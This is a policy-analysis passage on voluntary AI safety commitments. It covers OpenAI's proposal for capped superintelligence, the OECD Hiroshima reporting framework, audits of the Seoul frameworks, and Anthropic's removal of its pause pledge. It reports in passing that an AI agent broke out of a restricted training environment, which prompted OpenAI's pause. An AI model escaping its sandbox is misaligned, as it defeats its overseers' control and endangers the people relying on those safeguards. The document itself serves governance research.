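Frontier developers are now discussing a stricter kind of commitment. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for industry-wide limits on AI development (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). A week later, on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman set out a broader proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Companies would agree to limit how far superintelligence, meaning AI more capable than people, may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, but a developer would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each limit.

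OpenAI argues that cautious companies need shared rules so that they do not fall behind. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) says that the company had itself paused work on its strongest models that September, when an agent broke out of a restricted training environment.

Pachocki suggests using perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. If a model gives each correct next token (a word or part of a word) a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8. A perfect predictor would score 1. For N tokens, the loss is L = −(1/N) Σ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th correct token. Perplexity is e^L, so a lower loss always means a lower perplexity.

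Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures, offered to work on shared measures and called for companies to avoid AI improving itself without human oversight. But Kaplan thought loss had serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It measures a model after pretraining, the first stage, when the model learns to predict text. It therefore misses what the model gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches it to solve science problems and write code. A developer could stay below the limit and still make its model much more capable by putting more effort into reinforcement learning.

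Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* provides some evidence of how large this gap might be. It covers reasoning models whose weights are public. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on a broad capability index rose 52% as fast as they did at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same held for the leading companies' private models, a cap on perplexity could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that the result transfers neatly, especially since a cap would give companies a stronger reason to improve models in other ways.

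Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have built its position on the G7 code. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Pachocki linking the call for shared safety measures to an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Constantin traces OpenAI's proposal to earlier calls, including Altman's September appeal to the UN Security Council for shared frontier standards. Kaplan was responding to Pachocki. Both companies certainly knew of the Hiroshima Process, since they had signed the Paris Call, which credits it, three weeks before OpenAI's proposal.

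The content also owes more to safety frameworks and the Seoul commitments than to the Hiroshima Code. As in the Seoul commitments, a developer would have to demonstrate safeguards before crossing a threshold. Companies would share the same limits, which is new, since in Seoul each promised to set its own. OpenAI has not said where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that exceeded the limit. The G7 also left enforcement out of the Hiroshima Code, but voluntary schemes omit it so often that this is no sign of influence.

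The closest Japanese parallel is the 2016 controllability principle, which the G7 left out of the later Hiroshima Code. OpenAI wants the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, and its title resembles that principle. OpenAI could easily have reached the same idea from its own safety research or its trouble with the escaped agent, so the resemblance does not establish a connection.

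Independent testing is another possible link, because the code calls for it and companies have recently promised more of it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic attributes this to a promise it made in September. It also mentions a newer pledge that, as in 2023, came from Washington. In this pledge, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, companies agreed to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

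## What companies disclose under the Hiroshima reporting framework

Since February 2025, companies have been able to answer an OECD questionnaire about how they apply the Hiroshima Code of Conduct, and the OECD publishes their answers. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have taken part. The answers are the most direct public record of how frontier developers apply the code Japan brokered, but nobody checks what the companies write.

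### Reporting, verification and compliance

Companies describe their own practices under the framework, but it does not provide for independent checks of whether those descriptions are true or whether the practices meet the code. On its page of submissions, the OECD states that it does not "review, screen, verify, or redact" them, and that the brand it offers participants does not certify compliance with the code.

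A company that submits a report confirms that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge. The OECD cannot punish a false answer, but in the United States a false answer could lead to the kind of deception claim that Marchant described.

A developer can honestly report that it has never tested a model for help with weapons and still fall short of the code. One-line answers tell the public almost nothing, even though the developer giving them may have excellent tests and be complying. The difference between disclosure and compliance will matter more if governments start to rely on the reports, as Anthropic has proposed for Japan's planned legal duties.

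### How the framework works

The OECD ran its pilot from 9 July to 6 September 2024 and gave G7 members the results on 18 September, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). Participants included both developers and firms that sell AI compliance and auditing services. The OECD then looked for overlaps with other reporting schemes and launched the framework on 7 February 2025.

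The first version of the framework was open to organisations that develop or deploy advanced AI and are based in an OECD country, a member of the Global Partnership on AI (a related international body) or a country that adheres to the OECD AI Principles. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed independent assessment, produced jointly by the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, two US research and policy organisations. It points out that these rules excluded organisations from 13 countries in the Hiroshima Friends Group. One of the 13 is the United Arab Emirates, where two organisations had made the Seoul commitments.

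The rules were otherwise loose. The OECD defined "advanced" AI so broadly that a South Korean preparatory school could take part, and did.

The first questionnaire, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, has 39 questions in seven sections.

| Section | Questions | Main subjects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk identification and evaluation | 8 | Definitions of risk, testing before release, use of outside experts |
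| Risk management and information security | 8 | Use of test results, privacy, protection of model weights |
| Transparency reporting | 5 | Published information on abilities, limits and training data |
| Governance and incidents | 8 | Staff training, records, sharing information about incidents |
| Content authentication | 2 | Ways for users to recognise AI and its output |
| Research and investment | 4 | Work on safety and on social and environmental risks |
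| Human and global interests | 4 | Education, social benefits, UN development goals |

Nearly all the questions are open-ended, with no limit on the length of answers. None mentions weapons, offensive cyber capabilities or models that copy themselves, although the G7 listed all three in the code. The OECD asks how a company defines "unreasonable risks" and how test results inform its actions, but not which result would stop a release. The security questions follow the code more closely, since they cover access to unreleased model weights and programmes for detecting insider threats.

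The OECD publishes each report in full under the company's name and tells companies to leave out anything confidential. OECD staff analyse the set of reports as a whole, but nobody is responsible for reading and replying to individual reports. Business customers, researchers and officials can also read the reports. About half of the respondents to a survey by Bogen and colleagues had heard of the framework but did not know it in detail.

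Companies face no penalty for not reporting. At the launch, 13 companies promised to take part, and the first deadline was 15 April 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code*. All 13 eventually reported, which counts in favour of voluntary pledges, but Amazon's report is dated 31 October. Companies can also skip questions. TELUS Digital, a Canadian firm, marked several sections as not applicable because it does not deploy advanced AI.

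### Who has reported

The OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency*, published around the start of May 2025, announced the first 19 reports. TELUS Digital added a twentieth later that month, and the OECD analysed those 20 in September. Bogen and colleagues counted 24 by late November, and the Indian company Infosys brought the total to 25 on 29 December. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* page now describes the September study as covering all 25, but five of them, including Amazon's, arrived after it.

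A second round began in 2026. By 30 November, the OECD had published 35 reports from that round, 31 of them on 2 October.

| Developer | First-round report | Second-round report by 30 November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 15 April 2025 | 2 October 2026 |
| Google | 18 April 2025 | Apparently 2 October 2026 |
| Microsoft | 15 April 2025 | 2 October 2026 |
| OpenAI | 15 April 2025 | 2 October 2026 |
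| Amazon | 31 October 2025 | None |
| Cohere | None | 2 October 2026 |
| Meta, Mistral AI and xAI | None | None |
| DeepSeek | None | None |

The frontier developers DeepSeek, Meta, Mistral AI and xAI did not submit reports. DeepSeek is Chinese and was probably ineligible under the first version's rules. The other three, based in the United States and France, could have reported but chose not to. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the absent companies have weaker safeguards or just saw no benefit in reporting.

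Japan supplied nine of the 25 first-round participants, more than any other country. Japanese institutions have worked to recruit more. A laboratory at the University of Tokyo led the writing of a handbook on preparing the reports, which was used to train companies at an event (University of Tokyo, 2026). In June 2026 Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications published its own guide, with advice on each question.

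Among the second-round reports, 16 come from organisations that had reported before and 19 from newcomers. Ten of the newcomers are French, including the Paris transport operator RATP, although no French organisation took part in the first round. France holds the G7 presidency this year, which may help a government recruit domestic companies. It has had less success with frontier developers, since Cohere is the only prominent model developer among the newcomers.

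Participation by Japanese model developers has fallen. Preferred Networks, which builds the PLaMo language models, reported in 2025 but had no second report on the list by the end of November. Sakana AI, which signed the Paris Call, was not on the list.

### What the OECD found in the first reports

*How are AI developers managing risks?*, a September 2025 OECD study by Perset and Fialho Esposito, examined the 20 reports then available and called the results "preliminary insights". Companies volunteered these reports and described their own practices in them, so the findings cover only what participating companies say they do.

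The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, a summary of the study, covers five areas that matter here:

- **Identifying risk:** Companies combine measurements with expert judgement. Developers of highly capable models set capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards, and larger technology firms pay more attention to risks to society as a whole.
- **Testing:** Many companies use red-teaming and AI-assisted tools. They also test in secure environments and release systems in stages.
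- **Security:** Penetration testing, in which specialists try to break into a system, is common, as is real-time monitoring. A few companies are looking at security problems related to AGI.
- **Content labelling:** Most companies tell users when AI is involved. Larger firms are trying out watermarks and digital credentials, but few companies use them.
- **Governance:** Companies have set up specialist teams and committees, board oversight and plans for responding to incidents.

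The finding on capability thresholds is the most relevant to severe risks. The code does not include such thresholds, so companies were using a questionnaire about the code to report practices that came from elsewhere.

The summary uses words such as "many" and "most" without numbers, so it is hard to tell how common a practice is. According to the summary, several participants found the exercise useful internally because it clarified roles and improved communication between technical, legal and executive teams. That would be a real but modest effect on conduct. Bogen and colleagues asked submitters whether the process had prompted changes to internal policy, but their published findings do not include how many said yes.

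### Three answers on biological weapons

The risk that a model could help someone make a biological weapon is a good test of the reports, because the G7 lists this risk and developers can measure it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Preferred Networks all reported in April 2025, and their answers on this risk differ a great deal.

OpenAI wrote in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) that it evaluates models for chemical and biological capabilities, among others. A model that reaches its "High" level needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them before the company develops it further.

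Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) provides little information directly. Nearly every answer, including all those on testing methods, refers readers to the Transparency Hub on the company's website. The report does not mention biological weapons.

In its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), Preferred Networks wrote that it was "considering" red-teaming for its language models, and it gave no threshold for severe risks.

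| Statement relevant to the risk | Specific enough to check? | Already public? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI requires sufficient safeguards for "High" and "Critical" models | Partly, because the answer does not define "sufficient" | Yes, in its Preparedness Framework |
| OpenAI evaluates models for biological capabilities before release | Yes, by reading the system card (the safety report) for each major model | Yes, in the same framework |
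| OpenAI gives access to unreleased weights only to staff who need it | Not without access to the company | Partly, in a blog post on security |
| Anthropic publishes a model or system card, or an addendum, with every release | Yes | Yes, the cards are public |
| Anthropic's risk assessments are described on its Transparency Hub | Only by leaving the report and checking the Hub | Yes |
| Preferred Networks is considering red-teaming | Yes, by asking whether it has started | It cites no earlier source |
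| Preferred Networks discloses test results only if a contract requires it | Yes | It cites no earlier source |

The two frontier developers' best statements were already public, so a specialist would have learned little from their reports. OpenAI's most precise figures come from the system card for GPT-4o, which more than 100 outside testers examined before release. The Japanese company had the weakest practices of the three but disclosed more new information. Its models were probably much less capable than OpenAI's, so the missing tests were less dangerous than they would have been at a frontier developer.

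Preferred Networks also contradicted itself by writing, in answer to a later question, that it conducts red-teaming and third-party evaluations "as necessary" before release. It may have tested some products but not its language models. An auditor would have asked about the discrepancy, but the OECD does not review answers.

References to outside documents cause a different problem, because the documents change. OpenAI cited its Preparedness Framework without giving a version, and it published version 2 on the same day as its report, according to the policy dates listed by the Future of Life Institute (2025). Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy a month after reporting. The current text, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), is version 3.4, so a reader who follows the 2025 report's reference today may find a policy that did not exist when Anthropic wrote its answers.

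Other Japanese companies gave fuller answers but about different risks. NEC's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) describes red-teaming in terms of vulnerability checks and penetration tests. These can show whether an attacker could break into a system, but not whether the system would help a user grow a virus. NEC reports checking its internet-facing servers every quarter, a precise claim that only NEC can confirm. NTT (2025), the telecommunications group, sorts intended uses into unacceptable, high and limited risk. This scheme could easily miss a general model that is sold for office work but also gives good advice on pathogens.

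### Which rules the companies credit

The reports also contain evidence about Japan's influence, because the OECD asks companies which standards they use. Preferred Networks names Japan's AI Guidelines for Business as a basis for its risk definitions, metrics and governance policies. This is good evidence that Japanese soft law reached at least one Japanese model developer, though the company's unfinished plans for red-teaming suggest that the guidelines had not yet led it to test its models very rigorously.

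OpenAI lists "OECD and EU AI guidelines" alongside US and international standards as frameworks its governance follows. The mention of the OECD is weak evidence of indirect Japanese influence, especially since OpenAI was filling in an OECD form. In *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?*, Hersey (2025) noticed that companies reporting on the voluntary G7 code emphasised binding EU legislation as a source for their approach to governance.

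### Version 2.0

The OECD launched version 2.0 of the framework on 28 May 2026, after a pilot that spring. According to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, the new version keeps the seven sections but changes some questions and mixes multiple-choice answers with free text. Yasushi Masaki, the OECD's deputy secretary-general, said the simpler process would help small and medium-sized enterprises in particular, IT-Online reported. The OECD wanted to reach beyond large model developers to companies that build on or use their models.

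At the launch, 57 organisations had said they would take part. By the end of November, the OECD had published 35 second-round reports, so at least 22 of the 57 did not yet have one on the site.

Multiple-choice answers should make reports quicker to write and easier to compare. They are less useful for judging a frontier developer, because a company that runs one weak test for biological risks and a company that runs twenty good ones can both tick "yes". How useful the new version is for assessing severe risks therefore depends on how much the largest developers write in the free-text boxes.

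The OECD set 1 September 2026 as the cut-off for reports to be included in its next analytical review. It published 31 reports together a month later, and these are presumably most or all of the reports the review will cover. Because 16 organisations have now reported twice, OECD staff can look for changes in each one's answers, which was impossible in 2025. However, an improved answer could reflect better practices or just better writing.

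### Criticism and the OECD's response

Bogen and colleagues read the 24 reports available in late 2025, surveyed 110 people and interviewed some of those involved. They recruited respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, so the answers do not represent the whole industry. Google, Microsoft and Amazon donate to Brookings, and one author moved to Amazon's cloud business before publication. These ties might have softened the criticism, but it is still fairly severe.

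They concluded that most answers were "high-level and difficult to verify". Companies described red-teaming and safety evaluations but seldom gave error rates or test scores, and most did not clearly separate what they already did from what they planned. The reports were also hard to compare. Thirteen organisations wrote about company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one focused on models. The reports ranged from 9 pages to 60, with Microsoft's the longest. Bogen and colleagues put Anthropic's at 10 pages and OpenAI's at 30.

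Their most worrying observation is that the developers with the most resources and public attention may give less detail in the reports and direct readers to documents they control. Anthropic's answers fit that description well. In Anthropic's defence, copying a long safety policy into a form adds nothing for a reader who can open the original, but a fixed copy would have recorded what the company claimed in April 2025.

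The OECD has accepted part of this criticism. Participants had asked for clearer guidance and simpler formats, and Bogen and colleagues recommended a mix of structured and open questions, which version 2.0 has. They also wanted companies to say which parts of a report an independent auditor had checked, who did the audit and what it found. According to its disclaimer, the OECD still does not verify the reports itself.

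According to the OECD's summary of the first round, participants strongly objected to having their reports ranked, because ranking could penalise honesty and deter others from joining. The OECD agrees with them and recommends treating reports as "good-faith contributions". The OECD's *The HAIP reporting framework*, which draws on interviews with 11 of the first 19 participants, similarly argues for celebrating companies that publish.

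The fear is reasonable, and Habuka had warned of the same problem. A simple scoring system would mark down Preferred Networks for its candour about red-teaming and leave out Meta, which submitted nothing. But without any comparison, companies get little credit for good safeguards. The OECD could put some pressure on absent companies without ranking anyone by publishing a list of large developers that are eligible to report but have not.

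## Whether voluntary commitments changed what developers did

A voluntary commitment changes a developer's behaviour if the developer does something it would not have done, or would have done later, without the commitment. Researchers cannot observe what the developer would otherwise have done (the counterfactual), so they have to infer it.

### Telling a change from a coincidence

Suppose a developer promises in May that outside experts will test whether its next model can help with biological weapons, and they do so in October. The promise may have led to the tests. But if the developer had already hired the experts in March, it was only continuing an existing practice. If it expected a law to require such tests from January, the law probably had more influence than the promise. And if the developer had only published a policy on outside testing in October, its testing would not have changed.

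Publishing a policy is a kind of behaviour, and companies promised in Seoul to do it. A policy may also lead to safer conduct later, because staff can cite it when a manager wants to release a model early, but showing that this happened requires separate evidence.

The most convincing evidence would compare companies that made a commitment with similar ones that did not, before and after the commitment. If, for example, the share of companies using outside testers rose from 40% to 70% among signatories in the year after a pledge, and from 40% to 60% among similar companies that did not sign, the pledge could account for about 10 of the 30 percentage points. The main studies of AI commitments are simpler and mostly record what companies had published by a certain date.

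### The White House pledges

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the 16 companies that had made the pledges by 2024. They turned the eight pledges into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats. A company earned a point only if its own public documents published by the end of 2024 showed that it met the indicator. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

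The average score on the White House voluntary commitments was 53%. OpenAI scored 83%, Anthropic 80% and Google 77%, while Apple, which did not sign until July 2024, scored 13%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that their red-teaming covered every risk on the White House list, and only they could show that they shared non-public information with the government.

Companies scored poorly on protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues report an average of 17% in one place and 23% in another. Their paper also gives Palantir, a US software company, zero in one place and full marks in another, which accounts exactly for the difference. Either way, at least ten of the 16 companies scored zero.

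A company that scored zero may still protect its weights. The companies had promised public reports under only one of the eight pledges, and describing security measures in detail can help an attacker. High scores can also mislead. The average for watermarking and similar measures was 92%, partly because companies that make no audio or images received full marks. The average was 84% among the eight companies that do.

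The study provides little evidence on whether the pledges changed what companies did. Wang and colleagues searched for actions since the beginning of 2023, about six months before the first pledges, so a company could earn a point for a practice it had started before signing. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed in September averaged 45%. Two extra months can hardly explain such a gap. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's practices already fitted the pledges better, which would mean that signing did not cause the gap and that companies that were already careful signed first. They recommend that companies report, perhaps six months after making a commitment, what they did differently because of it.

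The pledges predate the Hiroshima Code, so none of this is evidence about Japan's influence. But because the pledges and the code overlap, the scores roughly indicate how much of the code these companies could publicly show they were following 14 months after the G7 issued it.

### Audits of the Seoul frameworks

The Seoul commitments are a better test in one respect, because companies promised to publish safety frameworks by a set date. Twelve of the 20 signatories had published one by December 2025. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British AI policy, notes that three of them, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had already adopted frameworks before the summit. The other nine, including Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, apparently published their first frameworks afterwards, and the Seoul promise is a likely reason for at least some of them. But by then companies could also see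 that the EU would expect such a framework.

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight signatories, including all three Chinese ones, had published nothing. So 40% of the companies did not keep their promise to publish, which was the easiest one to check.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) examined the 12 published frameworks. It names only six companies without one, apparently leaving out IBM and Samsung. It scored each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, OpenAI scored 33%, and Cohere came last with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54%.

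These percentages reflect a harsh standard that aviation took decades to reach. The researchers' organisation, SaferAI, also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati firm that came third. The researchers disclose this tie, and they published their reasons for every score.

The findings on wording matter more here than the totals. Most companies wrote that they "may consider" pausing, or would pause "as appropriate". A company can keep such a promise without doing anything differently, so even perfect compliance would not be evidence of changed behaviour. Provisions for keeping control of a model were weaker still, with a median score of 6%, because companies mostly described research they hoped to do.

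Some companies also loosened their frameworks after publishing them. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework let the company justify a release by comparing the added risk with that from competitors' models, which version 2.0 had not allowed. It also replaced the names of three internal councils with the phrase "appropriate governance function". Stelling and colleagues accept that a company may simplify its public text while its internal practice stays the same or improves, but outsiders cannot tell whether that has happened.

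Outsiders usually cannot tell whether a company follows its safety framework at all, as *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) notes. It mentions two companies, Anthropic and G42, that had committed to having outsiders check. Anthropic limited its review to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could therefore confirm that staff had written a report on a model's safeguards without having to find out whether the safeguards worked.

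### The 2026 safety index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, covers more than documents about risk. Its 37 indicators range from dangerous-capability tests to whistleblower protection. The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June, and seven outside experts then graded nine companies in the areas they knew best, from F (0) to A+ (4.3). The experts each decided how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades.

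Two of the indicators track participation in the Hiroshima reporting framework and the Seoul commitments. The table sets these against the overall scores.

| Company | Overall score | Signed in Seoul | Published a framework | Filed a Hiroshima report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 2.66 | Yes | Before Seoul | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | Yes | Before Seoul | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | Yes | Before Seoul | Yes |
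| Meta | 1.32 | Yes | After Seoul | No |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | 0.88 | Yes | No | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | No | No | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | Yes | After Seoul | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | No | No | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | Yes | No | No |

The three companies that filed Hiroshima reports have the three highest scores on the index, but this is weak evidence that the G7 scheme worked. All three had safety frameworks before the Seoul summit and before the OECD questionnaire existed, and they probably volunteered because they already had something to report. Filing is also one of the index's indicators, so it slightly raised their scores.

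Whether a company signed the commitments in Seoul is a poor predictor of the rest of its conduct. Alibaba did not sign but scored higher than xAI and Mistral, which did.

The institute kept 35 indicators from its previous edition, published in winter 2025, to track companies over time. Among the eight companies in both editions, one overall grade rose (Meta's), four fell and three stayed the same. The two new indicators, on safety incidents and military use, may explain part of the decline. Five companies had published or updated fuller frameworks in the meantime, but the institute connects this with approaching legal deadlines in the United States and the EU, so the fuller frameworks may owe more to law than to voluntary commitments.

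The index also reports that none of the nine companies had tested the main model the experts assessed in a human uplift trial, an experiment that measures how much a model helps people do something harmful. OpenAI disclosed that its staff were using its model widely before outsiders had finished testing it.

Under action 4 of the Hiroshima Code, developers should work towards reporting incidents to governments and others. OpenAI has reported under the code twice, but nearly three years after the G7 issued it, the company told the institute in its survey answers that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of a serious incident. OpenAI could argue that it is working towards the goal, because it regularly publishes accounts of how it disrupts malicious use of its models. Anthropic does have procedures for reporting serious incidents to the authorities, which it set out in a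 document about complying with Californian and European law.

The institute relies on companies' own statements and cannot verify them. It is also an advocacy organisation. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that it has long pushed for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk and that several of its experts share that concern. Mistral complained to Axios that the institute's method penalises developers who release their models' weights and let customers add their own safeguards. This might explain some of Mistral's low marks, but not its failure to publish the framework it had promised.

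Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that its survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies, citing their growing willingness to answer it. If he is right, being ranked against competitors has some effect on companies. The OECD has ruled out ranking for the Hiroshima reports.

### xAI's framework and the release of Grok 4

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, provides one of the clearer cases of a promise that led to a document. It published a draft framework in February 2025, the month of the Seoul deadline. The draft had specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities. xAI also committed in it to let outside red teams test its safeguards, and to notify law enforcement immediately in some circumstances.

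xAI published the final version in August 2025. Stelling and colleagues compared it with the earlier version and found that xAI had removed the specific thresholds. The company no longer committed to outside testing of its safeguards, and wrote only that it "may" show outside red teams unredacted copies of its publications and "may" notify law enforcement.

In July, between the two versions, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's abilities and safety tests. It had committed in its framework to share evaluation results. Stelling and colleagues add, citing the monitoring project AI Lab Watch, that Grok 4's results on cyberattack tests exceeded the thresholds in the February draft. xAI removed those thresholds a month later. Anyone relying on the February text would have been misled, though the timing does not prove that xAI dropped the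 thresholds because Grok 4 had exceeded them.

xAI could reply that the February text was only a draft. In that case, however, it had missed the Seoul deadline by six months.

The Seoul commitment probably led xAI to write a framework, or at least to write one by February. There is no sign that it altered the release of Grok 4. A year later, the institute's experts found that xAI still had no procedure connecting its thresholds to decisions about releasing models. The Hiroshima Code also calls for a report on each significant release, but it had no visible effect on Grok 4's release either.

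Public embarrassment seems to have worked better than voluntary commitments. In 2025 someone made unauthorised changes to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that a company gives its model. One change led to political censorship and another to racially charged statements. The Future of Life Institute records that xAI then began publishing its system prompts and promised to keep them up to date. OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which score far higher overall, do not publish theirs. Publishing the prompts required little of xAI, however, and deals with a much smaller problem than weapons or cyberattacks.

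### Anthropic drops its pause commitment

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is both the most favourable and the most discouraging example of a voluntary commitment. On 24 February 2026, in version 3.0, the company dropped its commitment to pause if its safeguards were not ready.

In its post on the new version of its policy, Anthropic (2026) credits the earlier version with changing its behaviour. To meet its own standard for chemical and biological risks, it developed classifiers, separate programs that check what users ask and what the model answers, and block dangerous content. It switched on this set of safeguards, known as ASL-3, in May 2025. This is the company's account of its own conduct, but it is more specific than most because it names the rule, the safeguard and the date. Anthropic also admits in the same post that other parts of its plan had failed.

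Anthropic might have built classifiers even without its voluntary policy, since no developer wants its product linked to a terrorist attack. Some competitors have built similar classifiers. Anthropic takes this as a sign that its policy encouraged them, and it may be right, but they could have been responding to the same danger.

Anthropic gives several reasons for dropping the pause:

- **Competition.** If one developer stops while others continue, less careful companies may take the lead. An Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.
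- **Ambiguous tests.** Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing them does not prove that the risk is high. Laboratory trials take so long that a more capable model is available before they finish.
- **Politics.** Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act. The US government has instead given priority to competitiveness and growth.
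- **Feasibility.** Some safeguards for more capable models may be impossible for one company. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged that the security needed to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by GovAI, that the old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, because reaching one could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

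Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It keeps the ASL-3 safeguards but moves protection of model weights against state-level attackers to its recommendations for the industry. Anthropic also promises a public report on overall risk every three to six months and a roadmap of safety goals that it will grade itself against.

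The critics disagree about what was wrong. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, thinks that the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it. He complains that Anthropic's employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, and that Anthropic benefited from people believing this. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), quotes Habryka and largely agrees. He credits Anthropic with announcing the change before it had to break the promise, but concludes that from now on there are "no commitments, only statements of intent". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI developers, wrote that he would feel betrayed if he had ever believed in the policy.

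Anthropic's defenders can point out that the pause was never unconditional. An earlier version of the commitment let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor was reaching the same threshold without equivalent ones. Williams and Freund were less troubled by the change partly for this reason, and partly because they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. Mowshowitz replies that the old clause applied when someone else had got there first, whereas Anthropic may now be the first to cross a threshold. That difference seems substantial, because a company that only keeps up with reckless competitors adds less risk than one that goes ahead of them.

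Williams and Freund came to see the update fairly positively, because they value the risk reports and prefer an honest policy to one Anthropic would not follow. They still think Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or board approval before it releases very capable models. They also feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse. By July, the Future of Life Institute's experts had concluded that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or voided their pause commitments. Google DeepMind loosened its framework before Anthropic did, so Anthropic did not start the trend, but it may have made such changes easier to defend.

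Anthropic never paused a model under its pause commitment. It followed its policy while the safeguards came at what it calls "reasonable costs", and rewrote the policy before reaching the levels where compliance might have meant falling behind competitors. Anthropic is only one company, but it has the best record in most of these studies. OpenAI did pause voluntarily in September 2026, but reportedly because an agent had escaped, not because a model had reached a threshold the company had set in advance.

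Japan's texts play almost no part in this history. Anthropic's explanation of the 2026 change refers to laws in California, New York and the EU, but to nothing from Japan or the G7.

### Companies in Japan

Evidence about Japan's own guidelines comes mostly from companies that apply AI, not from those that build frontier models. Reported use of the AI Guidelines for Business rose in the industry survey of late 2025, which suggests that they are reaching more companies. But "using" them could range from redesigning a product to keeping a copy on file. The AI Promotion Act had taken full effect on 1 September, a few weeks before the survey began, so some companies may have turned to the guidelines because there was now a law. It would be more revealing to ask companies whether they had delayed, altered or dropped a product because of the guidelines.

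LINE Yahoo's account of using the principles to write internal rules is more concrete, but it does not establish whether the company's engineers work differently as a result.

At Preferred Networks, which trains its own language models, the guidelines influenced policies first and may not have influenced testing at all. The company was considering red-teaming in April 2025, but without a second Hiroshima report, it is unclear whether that testing ever began.

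NEC checks its internet-facing servers every quarter, but a large technology company would probably do this even without a G7 questionnaire. Sakana AI signed the Paris Call in November 2026, too recently to judge the effect.

The best-documented effects of Japanese soft law are on internal rules at companies already inclined to follow it. These effects have some value for everyday uses of AI but do little to address AGI-relevant risks.

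### Japan AISI and the foreign laboratories

Japan AISI is the Japanese public body best placed to influence foreign frontier developers. It could do so through its evaluation guides, if a developer added a test after reading one, or by testing models itself before release. Testing before release would be much stronger evidence of influence, because the developer would have to hand over a model and might have to delay its launch if the results were bad.

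Japan AISI has memoranda of cooperation with two leading US developers. It signed one with Anthropic on 29 October 2025, agreeing to exchange information and best practices on how companies evaluate the capabilities, limits and risks of their models (Japan AISI, *米Anthropic社とMOCを締結しました。*, 2025). The memorandum with OpenAI dates from 29 May 2026 and covers an exchange of views on safety in particular industries, evaluation methods and cybersecurity (Japan AISI, *米OpenAI社とMOCを締結しました。*, 2026). Neither announced purpose includes giving Japan AISI access to a model.

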